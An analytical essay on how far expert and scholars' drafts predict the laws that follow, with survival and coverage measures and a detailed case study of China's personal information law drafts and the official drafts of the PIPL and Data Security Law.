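# How well expert drafts and model laws predict the legislation that follows

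## What counts as an expert draft, and how to measure what it predicts

An expert draft is a full proposed law that scholars or appointed experts write before or while a government produces its own text. It has articles, definitions and often penalties, but no legal force. In England and Wales, the Law Commission, a public body set up in 1965, sends the government reports on law reform, usually with a bill attached. In the United States, a standing body of lawyers writes uniform or model acts, which each state may enact whole, in part or not at all. In China, university or academy teams publish scholars' drafts as a reference for lawmakers. Several scholars' drafts of a general AI law now exist there, but there is no official draft.

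Someone who wants to forecast that law will therefore find a professor's text long before a bill, and must decide how far to trust it. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, wrote that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into legislative work and that sometimes the whole effort falters. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* similarly notes in its introduction that legislators have relied on expert drafts to varying degrees. Some of that variation probably depends on who asked for the draft and how late in the process it appeared, both of which a forecaster can usually look up.

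### Who asked for the draft, and when it appears

A draft has a mandate when a government body asked for it. Article 57 of China's Legislation Law lets the authorities invite experts to help draft laws on specialised subjects, or entrust the drafting to experts, research institutions or social organisations (China Daily, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). A forecaster can infer from a mandate that some official wanted a text and probably gave the drafters a sense of what would be acceptable, but a mandate doesn't guarantee that the law will follow the draft. DigiChina recounts that a Chinese government office requested the work behind the 2005 scholars' draft on personal information, yet little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

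Government funding is weaker evidence of official interest in a draft than a government request. The 20 scholars and experts in the Cologne interview released their AI draft as part of a government-funded research project. The funding shows that the state wanted the subject studied, but not that any ministry wanted that text.

Standing law-reform bodies choose much of their own work. According to the *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) of the Law Commission, ministers refer some projects to the Commission, and it selects others after consulting the public. Government departments sponsor the projects, but an agreement with the Ministry of Justice keeps the ministry from influencing the Commissioners' judgement. A Law Commission bill is therefore not a preview of government policy, even though a department thought the subject worth paying for.

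Other authors start on their own initiative, ranging from people with no contact with lawmakers to regular advisers. In March 2024 the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported on an AI law proposal by scholars from seven universities and research institutions, all of whom had taken part in legislative work before. The article named no government body as sponsor. Such a draft deserves more weight than its unofficial status suggests, though how much more is hard to say.

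The stage at which an expert draft appears matters at least as much as who sponsors it. Officials' later decisions and changes in the technology can overtake a draft published before any bill. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, advised readers of an August 2023 scholars' draft to look mainly at its structure and the key risks it tackles, because the legislative process had barely begun. Once a bill exists, an expert draft is closer to a proposal to amend it, and the bill itself is a better guide for forecasters.

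Sometimes an expert draft becomes the official one. The House of Lords has a special procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills, and twelve have gone through it. Once a government introduces such a bill, forecasters should treat it as an official draft, whoever wrote it. The text can still change after that. In China, for example, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress generally discusses a bill at three meetings before it votes.

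### Whether, when and what

A draft can inform three separate forecasts: whether a law will pass, when it will pass, and what it will say.

Whether a draft becomes law depends heavily on things outside its text, so a well-written draft may still fail. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of rules on marking AI-generated content, covers 43 legislative documents from the United States and the European Union, of which 7 became law. Most of the rejected bills lapsed when a legislative session ended. Those bills already had sponsors, which a professor's draft does not yet have. In 1991 the British Attorney-General explained why the government had brought in no bills for 34 Law Commission reports that contained draft legislation. His reasons, recorded in Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, included rejection of the policy and a view that the reform did not justify parliamentary time.

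The time from report to legislation varies widely even when the same body writes the drafts. In the Law Commission's public table of its reports, the 2023 review of arbitration law led to an Act in 2025. The 1998 report on the rules against perpetuities, which limit how long an owner can tie up property for future generations, led to legislation in 2009. A 2007 report on cohabiting couples is still pending. Probably no one could have predicted those gaps from the wording of the proposals.

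A draft is most useful for predicting a law's content, because that is what it spells out. Its provisions can also survive in other legislation when the draft itself fails. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, compared the 2010 US health care law with earlier bills from the same Congress and found matching provisions in 204 of them. Only four of the 204 became law on their own. Judging the bills only by whether they passed would miss what the other 200 had in common with the final law.

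### Survival, coverage and the baseline

Two rates describe how well a draft predicted the law as adopted. The survival rate is the share of the draft's provisions that appear in substance in the adopted law. The coverage rate is the share of the adopted law's provisions that the draft contained. Both need to be compared with a baseline of what a forecaster would have predicted from existing law and foreign models, without the draft.

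Suppose a professor publishes a draft AI law with 50 provisions. Two years later, a legislature adopts a law with 80 provisions that includes 30 of the professor's. Anyone who knew the country's existing law could have guessed 20 of those 30 in advance.

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival rate | 30 of the draft's 50 provisions | 60% |
| Coverage rate | 30 of the law's 80 provisions | 37.5% |
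| Coverage beyond the baseline | 30 − 20 = 10 of the law's 80 provisions | 12.5% |

The professor could truthfully cite the 60%, but survival alone rewards short, cautious drafts. Ten provisions that nobody disputes will all survive and leave most of the law unforeseen. Coverage alone rewards long drafts, since an author who proposes everything will match most of what passes, and a reader cannot tell beforehand which proposals will pass. A draft that mostly restates existing law can score well on both measures and still give the forecaster almost no new information, so the baseline is needed too.

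Taking out the guessable provisions also changes the survival rate. Suppose the 20 provisions that failed all departed from existing law. Then the draft made 30 novel proposals, of which 10 survived. A novel proposal in the professor's draft therefore had about a one in three chance of surviving, well below the 60% headline rate.

The baseline is the least certain of these numbers. One careful person might count 15 provisions as guessable and another 25, which would make the last row of the table 19% or 6%. The baseline also has to be written down before the forecaster sees the final text, because almost any rule looks obvious afterwards.

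The same asymmetry between survival and coverage arises when researchers compare bills by computer. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) matches each subsection of one bill with its closest counterpart in another, scores the match from 0 to 4, and divides the total by the highest score the first bill could have reached. It then repeats the calculation from the other bill's side and keeps the larger result, because averaging would make a short bill inside a very long one look unrelated. This works for finding linked bills, but a forecaster who did the same in the invented case would report the 60% and omit the 37.5%.

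### What counts as one provision

All of these rates are less firm than they look, because they depend on counting provisions, which vary in size. Wilkerson and colleagues count sections, since US drafting rules call for each section to contain a single proposition as far as possible, while Kim and colleagues count subsections. Numbered articles are a poor unit because one drafter will put into a single article what another spreads over five. For this reason, *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) measures the overlap between several countries' privacy laws by theme. In the invented case, if the final law's editors had merged 40 of the provisions that the draft missed into 20 longer ones, coverage would have risen from 37.5% to 50% with no change in anybody's duties.

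A draft and a law can also share a heading but set different rules. Both may have an article on high-risk AI systems, for example, but the draft may require a licence and the law only a report. Wilkerson and colleagues handle this by asking whether two texts share a "policy idea", which they define as a conferral of legal authority, meaning what governments, private bodies or citizens can or cannot do. By this definition, education subsidies for nurses and education subsidies for dentists share a topic but are different ideas. A one-word difference can be enough to make two ideas distinct, as in Kim and colleagues' example of "tax credit" and "tax exemption".

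Human coders often disagree about partial matches. Kim and colleagues needed more than two coders to settle 137 of the 300 pairs of subsections finally labelled partially related, but only 5 of the 801 labelled identical. Partial matches are likely to be common between a professor's draft and a law that has been through several ministries, so a survival rate is best given as a range, calculated with and without the doubtful matches.

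Some text matches carry no information. Wilkerson and colleagues had people read 3,400 overlapping passages, and the largest group was boilerplate, such as clauses that set up commissions or require reports. About 16% were shared policy ideas. Article 61 of China's Legislation Law requires every law to state the date on which it takes effect, so any scholars' draft with a commencement clause will have at least one clause with a counterpart in the law.

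Two texts may also match because both copied a third. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined non-binding guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, and found that some states had reproduced model text from TeachAI, a non-profit, almost word for word. Someone comparing only two of those states could easily conclude that one had followed the other. Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* gives an older example, in which seventeen states copied an Arkansas price-control statute verbatim or with minor changes, and the Arkansas text itself reproduced a model from the National Association of Retail Druggists.

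Drafts that borrow from the same source are not independent evidence, a difficulty political scientists call Galton's problem. Braun and Gilardi (2006) discuss it in their work on how policies spread. In 1889 Francis Galton objected to a comparison of customs across societies because the customs might all have come from one model, which would make many observations really one. Similarly, if three scholars' drafts of an AI law all take their risk categories from the EU's AI Act, they count as one piece of evidence about risk categories.

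An expert draft may also resemble a law because the official text influenced the experts. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that a bill that has been public for months may have shaped the other bills that resemble it. Similarly, professors who advise ministries may have seen an internal official draft before they wrote their own. The match is then poor evidence that the professors influenced the law, but it is still useful for forecasting, because their draft may be outsiders' only indication of what the unpublished text says. A shared source makes the draft less useful to a forecaster only if it was public all along, like a foreign statute, and then that source belongs in the baseline.

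### Drafts that led nowhere

Few people write retrospectives on drafts that led nowhere, so a collection of well-known cases will overstate how well expert drafts predict legislation, however carefully an analyst counts the provisions in each. The remedy is a list of drafts that somebody kept from the start, including those that failed.

By 31 March 2026 the Law Commission had published 262 law reform reports, of which 171 (65%) counted as implemented in whole or in part and 31 (12%) as rejected. Most of the others were awaiting a response or implementation, or a later report had superseded them. Looking only at the implemented reports would suggest that the Commission never failed.

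The 65% figure counts reports rather than provisions, so a report is treated the same whether Parliament enacted one of its recommendations or all of them. It also includes reports that are still being implemented. The body that wrote these reports has public money, sponsoring departments and its own route through the Lords. A professor who starts alone has none of these, so 65% is probably closer to a ceiling than an average for expert drafts in general.

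The rate also depends on which kinds of draft are counted. In the 1991 Hansard figures, governments had implemented 59 of the 93 reports that contained draft legislation for reform, or 63%. They had also implemented all 14 reports that recommended repealing obsolete enactments and 36 of the 37 that only consolidated existing legislation. Including the repeal and consolidation reports, whose drafts changed very little, raises the rate to 76%.

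Chinese scholars' drafts do not appear to have a comparable register. According to Global Times, scholars provide two or three drafts before an important law passes, but this figure covers only laws that passed, so it is not a success rate. A base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, has to start from the drafts or from the projects the state announced. Article 56 of the Legislation Law requires the Standing Committee's legislative plans to be public, so an analyst can take an old plan, list every law on it, and check which ones had a scholars' draft and which passed.

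## China's personal information law: the scholars' drafts of 2005 and 2019

Two teams of scholars published full drafts of a personal information law before the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021. A government office commissioned the first draft, finished in 2005, but it stalled for years and left few traces in the statute. The second, released in October 2019, had a state research grant but no mandate. About two thirds of its articles have at least a partial counterpart in the law, so it predicted the law better than the commissioned draft did.

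### The commissioned draft of 2005

Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led the team that wrote the earlier draft and described the work in an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). In 2001 China's leaders set up a high-level group on "informatization", the spread of information technology through government and the economy, with an office under the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2003 that office commissioned Zhou's team to work on personal information. The team finished its draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006.

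Ge Hong's Japanese-language article on Chinese privacy legislation, *中国における個人情報保護に関する立法の動向（一）* (葛, 2009), gives the most detailed description of the text. The drafting team translated the data laws of 18 countries and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, then wrote a single six-chapter statute covering both government bodies and everyone else. The draft required anyone outside government to register with a supervising department before collecting personal information, and to hold a licence if they collected it as their main business or for profit.

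The second part of Ge Hong's article, *中国における個人情報保護に関する立法の動向（二・完）* (2009), explains why the team also deliberately left special rules for sensitive information out of the draft. The EU's list of sensitive data included political opinions and religious beliefs. The team warned in its report that copying the list might conflict with the Chinese constitution, whose preamble commits the country to the Communist Party's leadership, and that copying it without those items would invite criticism from abroad.

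Early forecasts expected the law much too soon. In January 2005 Zhou told the People's Daily that the draft would "soon be put on the agenda for legislation", according to the article reproduced in *China introduces privacy law* (2005). In August 2006 Law Journal Newsletters (2006) forecast a major change in China's data protection "in the near future". But the legislative plan for 2008 to 2013 did not schedule the law and mentioned it only in a closing note, as a subject for further study.

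Zhou attributed the delay partly to a government restructuring in 2008 that moved the informatization work from the State Council's office to a bureau inside a ministry, after which the project lost momentum. He also said that before 2010 cloud computing, big data and similar technologies were too new to have caused the privacy problems that later made a law urgent.

The restructuring is the more convincing reason, because the office that gave the mandate then lost responsibility for the work. The other reason explains less, because lawmakers were evidently concerned enough to take narrower measures in the meantime. Zhou himself noted that they made some misuse of personal information a crime in 2009, issued a decision on online information in 2012 and amended the consumer law in 2013. In 2009, Ge Hong had offered different explanations. He wrote that the privacy framework of APEC, the Asia-Pacific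 economic forum, set its members no deadline, so China was under no outside pressure. He added that some of the framework's principles, such as a right to see and correct one's own records, fit poorly with China's political system. Zhou's 2021 account does not mention that conflict, but he was still advising on the bill and may have had reason to leave it out.

The legislative plan was a much better guide to timing than the draft. The PIPL entered the plan in September 2018 and passed just under three years later. The lawyer Mingli Shi used the plan to predict in *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (DigiChina, December 2020) that the law would pass by 2023, "possibly very soon", and it passed within nine months.

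### What was left of it by 2021

Little of the 2005 draft is visible in the PIPL because, as Graham Webster explained in DigiChina's *Forum*, technology and law had changed so much by the late 2010s that the draft was no longer fit for purpose. Like the draft, the PIPL does cover the state and private companies in one statute, tie processing to a stated purpose, let people see and correct their data, and provide for compensation. But all of this was common in foreign laws by 2005, and the drafting team had taken much of it from them.

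Most of the draft's more distinctive choices disappeared. The PIPL has no general duty to register or obtain a licence before processing. It does have a section on sensitive information, where Article 28 lists religious belief but not political opinion. This offered a way out of the dilemma that the 2005 team had avoided.

In 2009 Ge Hong thought the draft would undoubtedly have a large influence on the official bill, a sensible forecast given the mandate and the quality of the research. Ge Hong's criticisms of the draft proved more accurate. One was that registration would overload the supervising department with paperwork and leave it little time to pursue offenders.

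Zhou's ideas may have lasted better than his 2005 draft. In 2018 he argued that a privacy law should give companies their own reasons to protect data and not rely only on punishment. He saw this principle in the official bill's compliance audits, which companies could schedule themselves. He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but he took part in both efforts. A forecaster in 2019 would have learned more from his recent papers than from the 2005 draft.

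### The regulator that scholars wanted

The law did not fully adopt the supervisory structure proposed in either draft, and it departed further from the 2005 one. Article 55 of the 2005 draft placed supervising departments at national, provincial, city and county level. Article 57 let better-prepared regions add information committees, with outside experts, to hear appeals against government bodies. The drafting team's report left open whether the departments should be new agencies with their own staff and budgets or existing offices. Ge Hong expected existing government offices to get the work, because Beijing was trying to cut the number of agencies.

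The job went to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which did not exist when either of them wrote. WilmerHale's *China Issues Draft Guidelines on Online Privacy* recorded that it was created in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made the CAC the coordinator for online security, and the PIPL gave it the same role for personal information.

Some scholars kept pushing for a dedicated privacy agency. In the *Forum*, Shi named Zhou among them and said the proposal came from a worry that several regulators claim the same subject and none is clearly in charge, a problem Chinese speakers call "nine dragons governing water". The push failed, and Shi noted in 2023 that supervision was still split between the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others, with the CAC coordinating. One failure is weak evidence, but it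 should lower a forecaster's confidence in any scholars' proposal for a new regulator, including the national AI office in a 2023 scholars' draft of an AI law.

### The 2019 draft beside the law

*Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (Zhang and Ge, 2019) has nine chapters and 106 articles. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, led the research project, which the National Social Science Fund funded. The final law has eight chapters and 74 articles (China Justice Observer, *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, 2021).

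The table compares them on the main points. Its last column lists the part of the baseline, if any, that pointed to the law's rule. The baseline here includes the Cybersecurity Law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the Personal Information Security Specification, a non-binding Chinese standard.

| Subject | Scholars' draft of 2019 | PIPL | Result | Baseline for the law's rule |
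| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing outside China | Covers data of Chinese citizens anywhere (Art. 2) | Covers data of people in China, if the processor serves them or analyses their behaviour (Art. 3) | Changed | GDPR |
| Lead regulator | CAC coordinates, ministries supervise their own fields (Arts. 4, 83) | Same (Art. 60) | Kept | Cybersecurity Law |
| Grounds for processing | Consent or five others, without "legitimate interests" (Art. 30) | Longer list, also without "legitimate interests" (Art. 13) | Kept, with additions | National standard, in part |
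| Deemed consent | Handing over data can count as consent (Art. 33) | Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed (Art. 14) | Dropped | GDPR |
| Automated decisions | Explanation and consent, or else a right to human review or refusal (Art. 39) | Right to an explanation and to refuse; no unreasonable price differences (Art. 24) | Changed | GDPR, except on prices |
| Deletion | On request, for example after withdrawal of consent (Art. 44) | Also without a request (Art. 47) | Kept, with additions | GDPR, Cybersecurity Law |
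| Delinking | Platforms and search engines remove outdated material or links to it (Art. 44) | No equivalent | Dropped | None |
| Marketing calls | National do-not-call register (Arts. 47–50) | No equivalent | Dropped | None |
| Targeted marketing | One-click refusal (Art. 53) | Convenient refusal, or an option that ignores personal traits (Art. 24) | Changed | GDPR, in part |
| Data exports | Companies assess their own exports; CAC lists countries with equivalent protection (Arts. 54, 56) | CAC assessment, certification or a standard contract (Art. 38) | Changed; country list dropped | Cybersecurity Law and GDPR, in part |
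| Foreign police and courts | Foreign branches need approval to hand over data from China (Art. 61) | Anyone needs approval to hand over data stored in China (Art. 41) | Changed | A 2018 law on criminal evidence, in part |
| Government data sharing | Twelve articles (Arts. 71–82) | No equivalent | Dropped | None |
| Public interest lawsuits | Consumer and privacy groups; prosecutors if no one else sues (Art. 94) | Prosecutors, consumer groups and bodies the CAC names (Art. 70) | Kept | Consumer lawsuits, in part |
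| Fines on companies | 1% to 5% of turnover in China (Arts. 96–97) | Up to 1 million yuan; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Art. 66) | Changed | GDPR, in part |
| Large platforms | Nothing specific | Outside supervisors and public reports (Art. 58) | Only in the law | None |
| Storage in China | No general duty | State bodies, critical infrastructure and large processors (Arts. 36, 40) | Only in the law | Cybersecurity Law, in part |
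| Retaliation against foreign states | Nothing | Countermeasures (Art. 43) | Only in the law | None |

Anyone who read only the English translation would have got the first row wrong. The second paragraph of Article 2 refers in Chinese to processing *outside* China, but the translation says "within the borders", so the draft appears not to apply abroad. The English Article 25 repeats Article 24 by mistake, which leaves out the duty to set up an independent data protection unit. DigiChina warns readers that it did not check the translation. A forecaster who scores a scholars' draft from an unchecked translation may mistake translation errors for the draft's content.

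The fines differ more than they appear to in the table. If a regulator chose to fine a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, all of it in China, for infringing people's data rights, Article 97 of the draft required a fine of between 100 million and 500 million yuan. Under Article 66 of the PIPL, the same company faces a fine of at most 1 million yuan for an ordinary breach, and only if it refuses to correct the problem. It can be fined up to 500 million yuan only in serious cases. The draft capped fines for managers at 100,000 yuan, while in serious cases the PIPL allows fines of up to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban on holding senior posts.

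The PIPL kept some of the draft's other liability provisions and changed or dropped the rest. Under Article 102 of the draft, the police ministry could freeze the assets of foreign companies that seriously harmed Chinese citizens' data rights. Under the PIPL, the CAC can instead put such companies on a list and cut them off from Chinese data. Article 101 made a government department answer to the department above it, with disciplinary measures but no fines. Article 68 of the PIPL is similar. Both texts put violations on a company's credit record. The draft left penalties for marketing abuses to the telecoms regulator, but the PIPL dropped that article along with the marketing rules it enforced.

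### Survival and coverage

For the survival rate, an article of the draft counts as kept if its main rule reappears in the law, as changed if only part of it does or the terms differ materially, and as dropped if nothing corresponds. Article 33, for instance, counts as changed because the law omits its deemed consent but keeps a form of its rule against forcing people to consent. Sorting all 106 articles this way gives the following result.

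| Part of the draft | Articles | Kept | Changed | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General provisions and principles (1–22) | 22 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Standards, assessments, breach notices (23–29) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary duties of businesses (30–46) | 17 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Marketing (47–53) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Data exports (54–61) | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary duties of government (62–70) | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
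| Government data sharing (71–82) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Supervision and remedies (83–95) | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Liability and closing provisions (96–106) | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 106 | 42 | 28 | 36 |

The survival rate is therefore 40% (42 of 106) if changed articles don't count as surviving, and 66% (70 of 106) if they do. Another reader would probably classify a dozen articles differently, mostly by moving them into or out of "changed".

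Of the PIPL's 74 articles, the draft contained the substance of 36, part of 26 and nothing of 12. The coverage rate is 49% if partial matches are excluded and 84% if they are included. The 12 missing articles include those on the duties of large platforms, compliance audits, storage in China and countermeasures against foreign governments. Foreign companies would most have wanted to know about several of these in advance.

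Of the 36 articles dropped from the draft, 23 came from the chapters on marketing, exports and government data sharing. Those chapters were full of operating detail. They specified, for example, that a check of the do-not-call register stays valid for 30 days and that one department must answer another's request for data within 10 working days. Shi observes that Chinese laws tend to use broad language and leave the detail to implementing rules. The articles that survived often lost their specific numbers too. Article 92 of the draft gave officials seven working days to deal with a complaint, while the PIPL requires them to act "in a timely manner".

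### What the baseline already explained

The figures fall sharply when the baseline is subtracted. All 11 articles in the draft's chapter on principles survived into the law, but a reader of the GDPR could have listed nearly all of them, such as the requirements for a lawful basis, a clear purpose, accurate data and security.

Other matches come from the Cybersecurity Law. Article 28 of the draft, on notifying people of data leaks, repeats Article 42 of that law almost word for word. The draft's credit-record rule follows Article 71 of the law, and its clause encouraging private certification and risk-assessment services follows Article 17. The PIPL has its own versions of all three, so the Cybersecurity Law belongs in the baseline.

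The national standard explains some of what remains, since it already set out special handling for sensitive information and exceptions to consent. Zhou said that the standards included many procedures from companies such as Alibaba.

The baseline for the scholars' 2019 draft has to stop at October 2019, when the draft appeared. It therefore excludes China's Civil Code, which has a chapter on privacy and personal information but passed only in May 2020. The Civil Code does belong in the baseline for the official bill. Duan, Cai and Hu trace that bill to the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law in their law-firm commentary, *《个人信息保护法（草案）》浅析*. They also find borrowings from foreign laws, including the GDPR, in the bill's definition of personal information, its application outside China, its fines and its legal grounds for processing.

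Perhaps two of the 36 PIPL articles that the draft fully anticipated were hard to guess in October 2019. One is Article 13, whose list of legal grounds for processing data omits the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets companies process data without consent if their interests outweigh the person's. A forecaster who expected China to copy the GDPR would have expected that ground too. The national standard had left it out but was not law. The other is the article on public interest lawsuits, which prosecutors and consumer groups could already bring in consumer cases but which nobody had yet written into a general data law.

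Official approval before data goes to foreign authorities and the 5% ceiling on fines are partial matches that might also be counted. Coverage beyond the baseline is therefore 2 to 4 articles out of 74, or roughly 3% to 5%.

This probably understates how useful the draft was. The GDPR contains many rules, and a forecaster needs to know which of them China will adopt. The draft was right that there would be no "legitimate interests" basis for processing data and that an existing ministry-level body would coordinate in place of an independent regulator. It was wrong to include a list of approved countries, which also came from the EU model. Zhou described the PIPL's departure from the EU on this point as one of the law's Chinese characteristics.

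### Whether the authors already knew

The 2019 draft may have matched the law because Zhang and Ge knew what officials were planning. This is plausible because official drafting began about a year before they published. According to Conventus Law (2020), the Standing Committee's legislative affairs body and the CAC started work in 2018, the year the law entered the legislative plan. Because that work was already under way, forecasters could learn almost nothing new from the scholars' draft about whether or when a law would pass.

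Wang (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, writes that before the PIPL passed, Chinese academics broadly agreed on the need to protect personal information but disagreed about how to do it. Some wanted a private right that people could enforce in court, others wanted public regulation, and others wanted a mixture. Consistent with this, the draft's chapter on principles, where most people agreed, entered the law intact, while its provisions for putting those principles into practice fared worse.

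Zhang and Ge's draft differed from the regulator's public position on data exports, which suggests that they were not relaying an official text. DigiChina (2021) lists a CAC draft rule on data exports from June 2019, four months before the scholars' draft. That rule would have required companies to submit their exports to provincial cyberspace offices for assessment. Zhang and Ge proposed a lighter system that let companies assess themselves and exempted transfers within corporate groups. The regulator's approach came closer to the final law.

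Some provisions missing from the 2019 draft don't help establish whether the professors had inside information. For example, lawmakers added the duties of large platforms only in the second official draft, in April 2021, so no one could have passed them to the professors in 2019.

Of the matches between the scholars' draft and the official bill, the 5% ceiling on fines most suggests inside knowledge or direct influence. The GDPR's ceiling is 4% of worldwide turnover, but Zhang and Ge chose 5%, as did the official bill a year later. Officials may have taken the figure from the professors, the professors may have heard it from officials, or both may have settled on a round number a little above Europe's. It is not possible to tell which from the texts, but in each case the draft was a better guide to the bill's ceiling than the GDPR was.

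## Official drafts of Chinese data and AI rules, and how they changed

Zhang and Ge's 5% ceiling on fines reappeared in the first official draft of the PIPL in October 2020 and stayed in every revision until the law passed ten months later. Other parts of the text changed a good deal, so a forecaster who has an official draft still has to judge which parts will change. The drafts of the PIPL, the Data Security Law and the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI give some idea of which parts those are likely to be.

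### Two routes to a binding rule

A Chinese law usually starts as an entry in a legislative plan. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (2022) lists five-year, annual and special plans, along with some projects outside any plan. A drafting body, which need not be the legislature, then writes the bill. For example, the CAC was one of the PIPL's two principal drafters, according to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*.

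The Standing Committee usually reviews a bill at three meetings, known as readings, which typically span six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. Two readings are enough if the main parties broadly agree, and one is enough for a narrow or urgent bill. Between readings, the legislature publishes the text for comment and collects opinions from ministries, provinces and research institutions. It also uses local outreach offices and outside evaluations, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee then revises the bill and explains the main changes in a report.

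The CAC issues regulations without readings or a vote in the legislature. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes the process in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). One CAC bureau writes the text, often with outside experts, who sometimes draft parts of it. A single regulation can involve more than a hundred of these experts. The agency's other bureaus and other ministries review the text before the public sees it. After the comment period, the ministries review it again, and the CAC issues the final version, alone or with ministries that co-sign. Outsiders therefore usually see only one draft of a regulation, compared with two drafts of a law.

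### The personal information bill

The October 2020 draft of China's Personal Information Protection Law had 70 articles in eight chapters (*Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)*, translated by Creemers, Shi and Dudley, 2020). The April 2021 draft had 73 articles (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)*, DigiChina, 2021), and the final law has 74. The eight chapters kept the same subjects and order throughout.

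Of the 70 articles in the October 2020 draft, 69 have a counterpart in the law. The exception restricted state bodies from publishing people's data or passing it on. Of the law's 74 articles, 70 have a counterpart in that draft. Lawmakers added the other four in April 2021 to cover large platforms, contractors, the data of people who have died, and organisations that carry out public functions without being government departments. At the last reading they added no article on a new subject, and the total rose by one because they split the article on risk assessments in two.

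With partial matches counted, the first official draft had a survival rate of 99% and a coverage rate of 95%, compared with 66% and 84% for the 2019 scholars' draft. Unlike the scholars' draft, the official draft contained the rules on data storage in China, compliance audits and countermeasures against foreign governments, so foreign companies had ten months' notice of them.

These rates flatter the draft, because lawmakers changed many articles from the inside. The table follows the main points through the three texts.

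| Subject | October 2020 | April 2021 | Law of August 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal grounds for processing | Consent, four other named grounds, and any in other laws | Adds information already public | Adds staff management |
| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Same | Same |
| Exporting data under a contract | Any contract that meets the law's standards | The CAC's standard contract | Same |
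| Large platforms | Nothing specific | Outside supervisors, action against offending sellers, public reports | Same, plus a duty to write fair platform rules |
| Special rules the CAC must write | None named | For sensitive data, facial recognition and AI | Adds small companies |
| Prices set by algorithm | General fairness duty | Same | Ban on unreasonable price differences |
| Moving one's data to another company | Nothing | Nothing | A right, on conditions the CAC sets |
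| Refused requests | Company must give reasons | Same | Person can also sue |

In 2020 a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra called the first draft "likely to be adopted as is". The structure and fines did stay largely the same, but duties for platforms were added six months later.

Most of the changes at the last reading had public precedents outside the drafts. *Brief Comments on the Personal Information Protection Law* (Duan, Cai and colleagues, 2021), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, traces the right to data portability to the GDPR. It also notes that the national standard already treated the data of children under 14 as sensitive, a classification the law adopted only at the last reading. Shortly before the vote, the market regulator had issued two draft rules against price discrimination by algorithm. A forecast based only on the official drafts would have missed all three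 changes.

Late changes also relaxed the bill in places. Under the April 2021 draft, companies that used a person's public information had to work out why it had been published, and be cautious if they could not. The final text allows reasonable use unless the person objects, but still requires consent where the use would significantly affect them. Duan and colleagues note that this wording is closer to the Civil Code. The staff-management ground also meant employers did not need each worker's consent where workplace rules or a collective contract covered the processing.

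### Late penalties in the Data Security Law

The Data Security Law covers all kinds of data and treats it mainly as a matter of national security. It had been on the legislative agenda since September 2018, and the first draft, published in July 2020, had 51 articles in seven chapters (WilmerHale's *China Publishes Draft Data Security Law* (2020)). The law passed on 10 June 2021 with 55 articles in the same seven chapters.

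Most of the Data Security Law's mechanisms were already in the first draft. The text in DigiChina's *China's 'Data Security Law (Draft)'* (2020) graded data by importance, required regions and ministries to list "important data", and set up national security reviews that nobody could appeal. It also allowed countermeasures against countries that discriminated against China in data trade.

The Data Security Law's most serious category, "core state data", was in neither the 2020 draft nor the April 2021 draft. It covers data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests. It first appeared in the adopted text, with fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan, as Duan, Cai and Hu (2021) explain in *A New Chapter in Data Security Governance*. The 2020 draft had capped fines for ordinary breaches of security duties at 1 million yuan, so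 a company that relied on it would have underestimated its maximum fine by a factor of ten. The company could not have prepared for the new category either, because the law left the details for later. Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Data Security Law* (2021), a commentary from the law firm Covington, found it unclear how a company could tell whether it held such data.

The rule on giving foreign police and courts data stored in China became stricter in stages. The 2020 draft required prior approval but set no fine for violations. The April 2021 draft added a penalty, and the final law raised the maximum to 5 million yuan.

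The PIPL's highest fines did not change between draft and law, while the Data Security Law's rose, perhaps because the PIPL's draft ceiling was already above Europe's in percentage terms. After the first reading of a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, the Constitution and Law Committee also raised the fines for selling uncertified security equipment. Lawmakers did not lower the top fine in any of the three texts, so the figure in an official bill looks more like a minimum than a midpoint, though the sample is small.

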